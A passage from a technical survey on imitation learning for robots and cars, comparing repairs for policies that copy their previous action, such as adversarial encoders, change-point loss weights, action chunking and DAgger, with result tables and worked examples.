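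A gate can instead control when the policy uses its memory. Gao and colleagues train one policy with memory and one without, then compare their errors on held-out demonstrations. They use the steps where memory clearly reduces the error as training examples for the gate, whose only inputs are the current image and the robot's joint readings. They then freeze the gate and retrain the policy. In a task where the robot has to remember the colour of a bin, the gate stayed closed 73 per cent of the time. On standard tasks that need no memory, it was almost always closed, and the policy performed about as well as one without history.

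Using held-out demonstrations keeps memorised details from influencing the gate, but these demonstrations contain the same correlations as the training data. If copying the previous action predicts the expert's action well, memory will reduce the error on the held-out steps and the gate may open. In Park and Levine's experiments, adding history lowered the prediction error but could still lower success. A developer who uses such a gate should therefore also compare rollouts with the gate open and closed.

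*Elastic Decision Transformer* (Wu, Wang and Hamaya, 2023) chooses the length of the history by expected reward instead of prediction error. Suppose two recorded trajectories pass through the same state, and one then ends well and the other badly. If the history includes the earlier steps of the bad trajectory, the model will tend to continue along it, but with a shorter history that omits those steps, it can switch to the good one. The model estimates the best reward it could achieve with each history length, then acts using the length with the highest estimate.

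Varying the history length scored 89.0 on recordings of mixed quality from a simulated hopping robot, compared with 67.6 for a fixed history of 20 steps and 62.6 for one of five. On better recordings of the same robot, the variable length and the 20-step history scored almost the same, 63.5 and 63.6. The method resembles clearing a navigation policy's history when the policy gets lost, but it can keep part of the history and needs no alarm to trigger it. However, it needs recordings that include rewards, which ordinary demonstrations usually lack.

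## Repair by changing the loss or the data

When a task needs the history and nobody can say in advance which parts matter, a developer can keep the input unchanged and change the training instead. Some methods change the loss, the error that training minimises. Others change what the policy has to predict or the demonstrations it learns from.

### Hide only what the previous action does not share with the next

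In 2020, Wen and colleagues proposed removing information about the previous action from the policy's internal features. An encoder $E$ turns the observation history into features $e_t$, and a network $F$ predicts the current action from them. An adversary network $D$ learns to recover the previous action from the same features, while the encoder learns to produce features that prevent this.

Removing everything about the previous action would do too much damage. A red light now implies that the driver was probably braking a moment ago, so the encoder would have to hide the light as well. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the expert's current action:

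$$\min_{E,F}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(e_t), a_t\big) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_E(e_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) - \alpha\, \mathcal{L}\big(D(\mu_t, a_t), a_{t-1}\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the squared error, and $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ weight the two added terms. The encoder outputs a normal distribution $p_E$ with mean $\mu_t$, and $e_t$ is a sample from it. The middle term is an information bottleneck, a penalty that grows with the amount of information the encoder passes on.

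While the expert keeps braking, the adversary can predict the previous action from the current one, so the encoder gains nothing by removing information about the red light. When the expert starts driving, the adversary receives "drive" as the current action and would predict that the previous action was also "drive". Features that reveal the earlier braking would correct this prediction, so the encoder learns to drop them.

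The table gives average rewards on four of the six simulated control tasks. All the cloned policies received two frames. DAgger also collected 1,000 answers from the expert.

| Task | Plain history | Bottleneck only | Adversary without current action | Full method | DAgger | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 293 | 473 | 322 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 962 | 1,310 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
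| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1,260 | 795 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |
| Ant | 1,750 | 2,030 | 1,629 | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |

The full method beat the plain history baseline on all six tasks, but which of its parts mattered varied by task. On HalfCheetah, the bottleneck alone did just as well, and on Walker2d, giving the adversary the current action wasn't necessary. On Humanoid, the full method scored only 671, compared with the expert's 4,963.

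A developer can't choose between these policies by their error on held-out demonstrations. On Hopper, the version with the conditioned adversary and no bottleneck had more than ten times the error of the plain policy (0.00948 against 0.00089) but earned more than twice the reward.

The method needs only recordings, but someone has to specify the surrogate. For example, an adversary trained to detect the previous action won't stop a policy from relying on a step count. Wen and colleagues also found no significant improvement when they used the method with camera images.

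### Give more weight to the moments when the action changes

A simpler repair is to give mistakes at change points more weight in the loss. In the traffic light example, the action changes in only one of the 99 predictions, so a policy that copies the previous action makes one mistake. A policy that follows the light but misreads it in three of the other frames makes three mistakes, so ordinary training favours copying.

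If the frame with the change counts $w$ times and every other frame counts once, the total costs are

$$\text{copying: } w, \qquad \text{following the light: } 3.$$

When $w$ exceeds 3, missing the change adds more to the weighted error than the three misread frames do. With $w = 4$, the weighted error rate is 4/102, or 3.9 per cent, for copying and 3/102, or 2.9 per cent, for following the light. But if one of the three misread frames is the change, following the light has a total weighted error of $w + 2$, which is higher than copying's $w$ whatever the weight.

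Weights also don't make the light easier to read. In the waiting car example, a weight of 4 on the changes raises the model's estimated chance of going after a green reading from 25 to 57 per cent. The car would no longer get stuck, but it would set off the first time it misread a red light, and in about three waits out of four this would happen before the light changed. The method is safe only if training with the extra weight also improves how well the network reads the light.

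In 2021, Wen and colleagues weighted training frames by the error of a network that predicts the current action from past actions alone. They either gave a fixed higher weight to the frames with the largest errors or let the weight rise smoothly with the error. In the driving simulator CARLA, with the car's speed hidden, the weighted policy had a lower error than the unweighted one, both at change points and on other frames. The same was true on the training data, even though the unweighted policy had been trained to minimise the average error on that data. The weighting therefore seems to have helped the network find a better solution than ordinary training did.

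The table shows the share of 100 test drives in dense traffic that each policy completed. History dropout randomly hides past frames during training.

| Method | Speed shown | Speed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Plain history | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| History dropout | 34.0% | 25.3% |
| Adversary | 35.7% | 27.4% |
| DAgger, 120,000 expert answers | 35.2% | 28.3% |
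| Change-point weights | 43.4% | 36.8% |

When the policy received its speed as an input, weighting only brought it back to the level of a policy without history. When the speed was hidden, the weighted policy made the best use of the history.

Results depend heavily on which frames get more weight. A policy trained with boosting, a standard technique that gives more weight to whatever the policy gets wrong, completed 3 per cent of drives with the speed shown, while one trained with more weight on rare actions completed 20.3 per cent.

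Training with change-point weights requires no expert or simulator, but a developer has to tune the weights in rollouts. The policy still copies if the weights are too small and neglects ordinary frames if they are too large. Some policies trained with overly large weights failed even to stay in their lane. The problems with selecting change points also affect weighting, since noisy labels can get large weights and a predictable step in a fixed routine gets no extra weight. In the number sequences, the researchers knew which prediction the shortcut missed, so they could put a 40-fold weight directly on it.

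### Predict the change in action

Chuang and colleagues divide the policy into two streams. The first receives the history and learns to predict the change in action, $r_t = a_t - a_{t-1}$. The second receives the current observation and a summary $m_t$ from the first stream, and predicts the action itself. Training signals from the second stream can't pass back into the first, since they would teach it to supply the previous action.

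The summary should add to what the previous action already reveals about the next one. Once $a_{t-1}$ is known, $a_t$ and $r_t$ contain the same information, so

$$I(m_t; a_t \mid a_{t-1}) = H(r_t \mid a_{t-1}) - H(r_t \mid a_{t-1}, m_t) \;\ge\; H(r_t \mid a_{t-1}) - H(r_t \mid m_t).$$

$H$ is the remaining uncertainty, which cannot decrease when $a_{t-1}$ is no longer available. Because the data determine the first term on the right, the memory stream can raise the lower bound by predicting $r_t$ more accurately.

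At the traffic light, a stream that always predicts zero change is still wrong in only one frame, so the new target doesn't remove the imbalance that change-point weights address.

Like change-point weighting, this method needs only recordings and avoids training an encoder against an adversary. Chuang and colleagues report that it outperformed both adversarial training and change-point weighting in CARLA with the speed hidden, and in simulated control from images. They concede that they can't guarantee it removes all information about the previous action. The current observation can also leak that information if it includes a speed reading, because the observation goes straight to the second stream.

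### Predict past actions as well as future ones

Unlike methods that reduce reliance on the history, past-token prediction encourages the network to preserve information from it. Torne and colleagues found that diffusion policies depended less on their past actions than the demonstrators did on theirs, so they trained the policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones.

The image encoder is first trained with a short history, then frozen while the rest of the policy is trained on 16 past time steps. On four real-robot tasks that require memory, such as delivering exactly two scoops, policies trained this way with past-token prediction had an average success rate of 70 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for policies without history. Policies with the same history but no past-token prediction almost always failed on three of the four tasks.

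The policy can also use its reconstructions of past actions after training. It generates several sequences of past and future actions, and the robot carries out the future actions from the sequence whose past actions best match those it actually took. With five sequences instead of one, the success rate rose by about 5 percentage points on three difficult simulated tasks.

Later results are less favourable. Agarwal and colleagues included past-action prediction in all their plain-history policies, and longer histories still didn't always help. When they examined the components' effects, freezing the encoder contributed to success, either alone or with past-action prediction. There were exceptions, including a task in which the robot pushes a block away and returns it. In the comparison with key-frame policies described earlier, past-token prediction helped with replacing a mug but not with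 searching drawers.

The method needs no expert or simulator, but it assumes that the policy makes too little use of its past. If a policy already copies its past actions too much, an objective that preserves those actions could worsen the problem. An extra target can also do harm even when it is relevant to the task. In the password task, training the encoder to predict the number of presses made the policy worse.

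### Why predicting further ahead discourages copying

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign that is visible from far away. The recording has 100 steps, and the driver changes from driving to braking once, near the middle. A policy that predicts one action at a time by copying the previous action is wrong in one of 99 predictions.

Suppose the policy instead predicts chunks of ten actions. A policy that copies fills each chunk with the previous action. The chunk that starts at the change then has ten wrong actions, the chunk that starts one step earlier has nine, and so on, for a total of $10 + 9 + \dots + 1 = 55$. The recording has 90 chunks, so copying gets 55 of 900 predicted actions wrong, or 6.1 per cent, up from 1.0 per cent with single actions. A policy that uses the sign but misreads it at the start of three chunks gets 30 wrong. Training on chunks therefore favours the policy that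 uses the sign, whereas training on single actions favoured copying because it made one error rather than three.

This works only because the change is foreseeable. A red light doesn't show when it will turn green, so a model that reads every frame correctly still gets $9 + 8 + \dots + 1 = 45$ actions wrong. If it misreads three frames, none of them near the change, the total rises to 75, and copying is again better, with 55 wrong. Longer chunks therefore help most when the scene shows what will happen next, as when a robot arm moves towards a particular button.

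### Why executing chunks helps

Predicting a chunk of actions and executing it without observing again are separate decisions. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) studied policies that receive a single observation, so the benefits they measured can't come from less copying of a long history. They compared chunking policies with delayed policies, which choose one action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps ago. If a delayed policy performs equally well, committing to a sequence can't explain the benefit of chunking.

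The table gives success rates on two sets of tasks from Libero and two tasks from Robomimic, both simulated benchmarks with human demonstrations. The random-delay policy draws a new delay at each step.

| Task | Current observation, one action | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
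| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

An old observation helps partly because demonstrators pause. In a drawer task, the demonstrator stops at the handle for several steps before pulling. The current image doesn't show how long the policy has waited, so a policy given only that image mixes waiting and pulling. An image from before the pause shows more clearly when to pull. Across Libero-90, the observation from ten steps earlier predicted the demonstrators' actions better than the current one.

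Old observations are also closer to the expert's, because the policy has had less time to drift. Lazzati and colleagues prove that in a worst case with smooth, deterministic dynamics, a small error can grow in proportion to $2^H$ over $H$ steps if the policy uses the current state. Chunks of $k$ steps and a delay of $k$ steps share the same bound, with growth at most proportional to $(k+1)^{H/k}$, provided that the policy predicts equally well that far ahead. For 100 steps and $k = 10$, these factors are about $10^{30}$ and $3 \times 10^{10}$, both far too large to describe a real robot.

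On Robomimic, a fixed delay didn't give the full benefit of training on chunks. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to an "implicit ensemble". A policy trained on chunks learns to predict each action from many different delays, and using all these predictions averages out some of their individual errors. Random delays also use all these predictions, and they matched or exceeded chunks on three real-robot tasks. Combining several separately trained policies improved results further, raising success on Transport from 12.6 to 41.5 per cent.

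These experiments ran at 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60, delayed policies no longer performed as well as chunks. Park and Levine found a similar result in their simulator at 50 actions per second, where random delays did well but chunks did better.

Using chunks requires neither knowledge of the surrogate nor an expert, but it slows reactions. A robot that executes chunks of ten actions at 20 actions per second may take half a second to react to a stuck drawer.

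Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) that a longer history can avoid this drawback. They trained policies to predict 15 actions and varied how many the robot executed before the policy used new observations. On a furniture assembly task with 1,000 scripted demonstrations, policies with 12 to 20 frames of history did best when they executed fewer than four actions, reaching 93.2 per cent. The best policy with two frames executed six actions and reached 90.6 per cent. With only 200 demonstrations, the long-history policies still did poorly when they executed fewer than four actions.

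The 2.6-point difference is small and conflicts with Park and Levine's finding that their policies could do worse with history even with unlimited data. The two studies used different tasks, inputs and networks, so a developer can't assume that either result will hold for another system.

### Ask the expert about the learner's own trajectories

DAgger changes the data instead, by adding the expert's answers for situations that the policy has reached. If the car is stopped at a green light, the expert answers "drive". The new data contain many cases in which the previous action was braking and the right one is driving, so copying the previous action becomes a poor way to predict the right one.

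DAgger doesn't require anyone to know the surrogate, but an expert has to answer many queries. On Walker2d, the reward reached 701 after 100 queries and 2,170 after 1,000, well above the adversarial method's 1,296. On Humanoid, it reached only 812 after 500,000 queries. In CARLA, with speed included in the input, DAgger drove faster than the policy trained with change-point weights (18.5 versus 14.9 kilometres per hour) but had more collisions (60 versus 43).

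Expert corrections can also repeat the problem. Zeng and colleagues used a variant in which a person marks where a failed run needed help and the expert takes over from there, adding 40 corrections in each of three rounds. The policies got better at inserting and screwing in a table leg, but those trained on an expert with hidden habits kept lining up the leg without ever inserting it. The corrections contained the same pauses and repeated alignments as the original demonstrations, and two frames of history were still too few to determine when to stop.

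### Find the inputs that cause the expert's actions

The targeted interventions of de Haan and colleagues need fewer answers from the expert, or none. They train a network with a random selection of its inputs switched off in each example, so that it can act on any selection. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion selections, too many to try, so the method assumes that including an input changes the score by a fixed amount. It runs the network on a few selections, estimates these amounts by linear regression, and concentrates on the selections that look best.

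The score can be either the reward from a rollout, which requires a simulator or a safe place to practise, or agreement with the expert on the states where the selections disagree most. With expert answers, the method earned more reward than DAgger on MountainCar and Hopper while using far fewer answers. DAgger needed hundreds of answers to catch up on MountainCar.

The method works only if causes and surrogates are in separate inputs. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the three MountainCar inputs by a fixed rotation, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. Images must first be compressed into a few separate factors, which is difficult. In Wen and colleagues' test on Hopper with two frames, the method earned a reward of 145, less than the plain history baseline. The method also helps little with an input such as speed, which a car needs but which also reveals its last action.

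### Record recoveries and replan the demonstrations

Recorded recoveries provide some of DAgger's benefit without repeatedly querying the expert. During recording, someone disturbs the car or robot and stores the expert's correction as the right action. The disturbed motion no longer matches what the expert intended a moment earlier, so copying recent motion becomes a less reliable way to predict the expert's action. If the disturbance is also stored as a label, the policy will learn to swerve.

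Training on recoveries from disturbances isn't sufficient by itself. The CARLA recordings already included such disturbances and shifted camera views, but the plain-history policy still did worse than the one without history when both received the car's speed as input. Recoveries cover only the disturbances that someone thought of, and examples of correcting a sideways push don't teach a policy to start a stopped car.

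A script that produces demonstrations can choose a new plan at every step. The history then contains no information about the current plan, so $I(a_t; h_t \mid s_t)$ is zero. Park and Levine found that this narrowed the gap between policies that choose one action at a time and policies that execute chunks of actions, but didn't close it. They compared policies without history, so the experiment doesn't show whether replanning at every step would also prevent a long history from harming a policy.

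Zeng and colleagues found a larger effect with experts whose actions depended only on what the policy could see. On four simulated tasks, policies trained on these experts did best when they observed the scene after every action, whereas policies trained on human demonstrations did best when they took more actions between observations. When the scripted expert for the furniture task was given pauses and other habits that depended on things the policy could not see, taking more actions between observations was again better. With only 100 demonstrations, however, even the policy trained on the expert without such habits did best when it took four actions between observations.

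Replanning at every frame requires a scripted expert, because a person can't discard their plan 20 times a second. Replanning removes the expert's habits, but actions still persist from one frame to the next. A driver who reconsiders at every frame still brakes for as long as the light is red, so copying the previous action still predicts the recordings well.

### Match the repair to the diagnosis

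The table starts from the results of the earlier tests. It helps to try one repair at a time and compare it with the unrepaired policy under the same changed conditions, because several of these methods improve rollouts but raise the error on recordings.

| Diagnosis | Repair to try | Test to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The current input shows the whole state, and the policy does better without history | Remove the history | Check whether the current input still reveals the previous action |
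| The policy misses change points, and its actions are more predictable than the expert's | Change-point weights or residual action prediction, then the adversary | Score change points separately, and measure predictability again in rollouts |
| The policy relies on elapsed time, input length or its place in a routine | Demonstrations with varied pauses, starting points and orders | Swap in a history of a different length or order that leads to the same state |
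| The policy ignores an event that it has to remember | Past-token prediction with a frozen encoder, or selected key frames | Swap in a history that leads to a different state, and score whether the action is right |
| A policy with little or no history stalls or repeats itself where demonstrators paused | Action chunks or random delays, or a longer history if there are many demonstrations | Change the scene suddenly and measure the reaction time |
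| Policies with and without history both fail after a push | DAgger or recorded recoveries | Push in new directions and at new moments |
| One of a few separate inputs is probably a false cause | Targeted interventions | Retrain without that input and compare rewards |
| The expert knew something that the policy can't see | Add the missing information, or collect expert answers with the policy's own actions in the history | Start the policy with a wrong guess and see whether feedback changes its next action |
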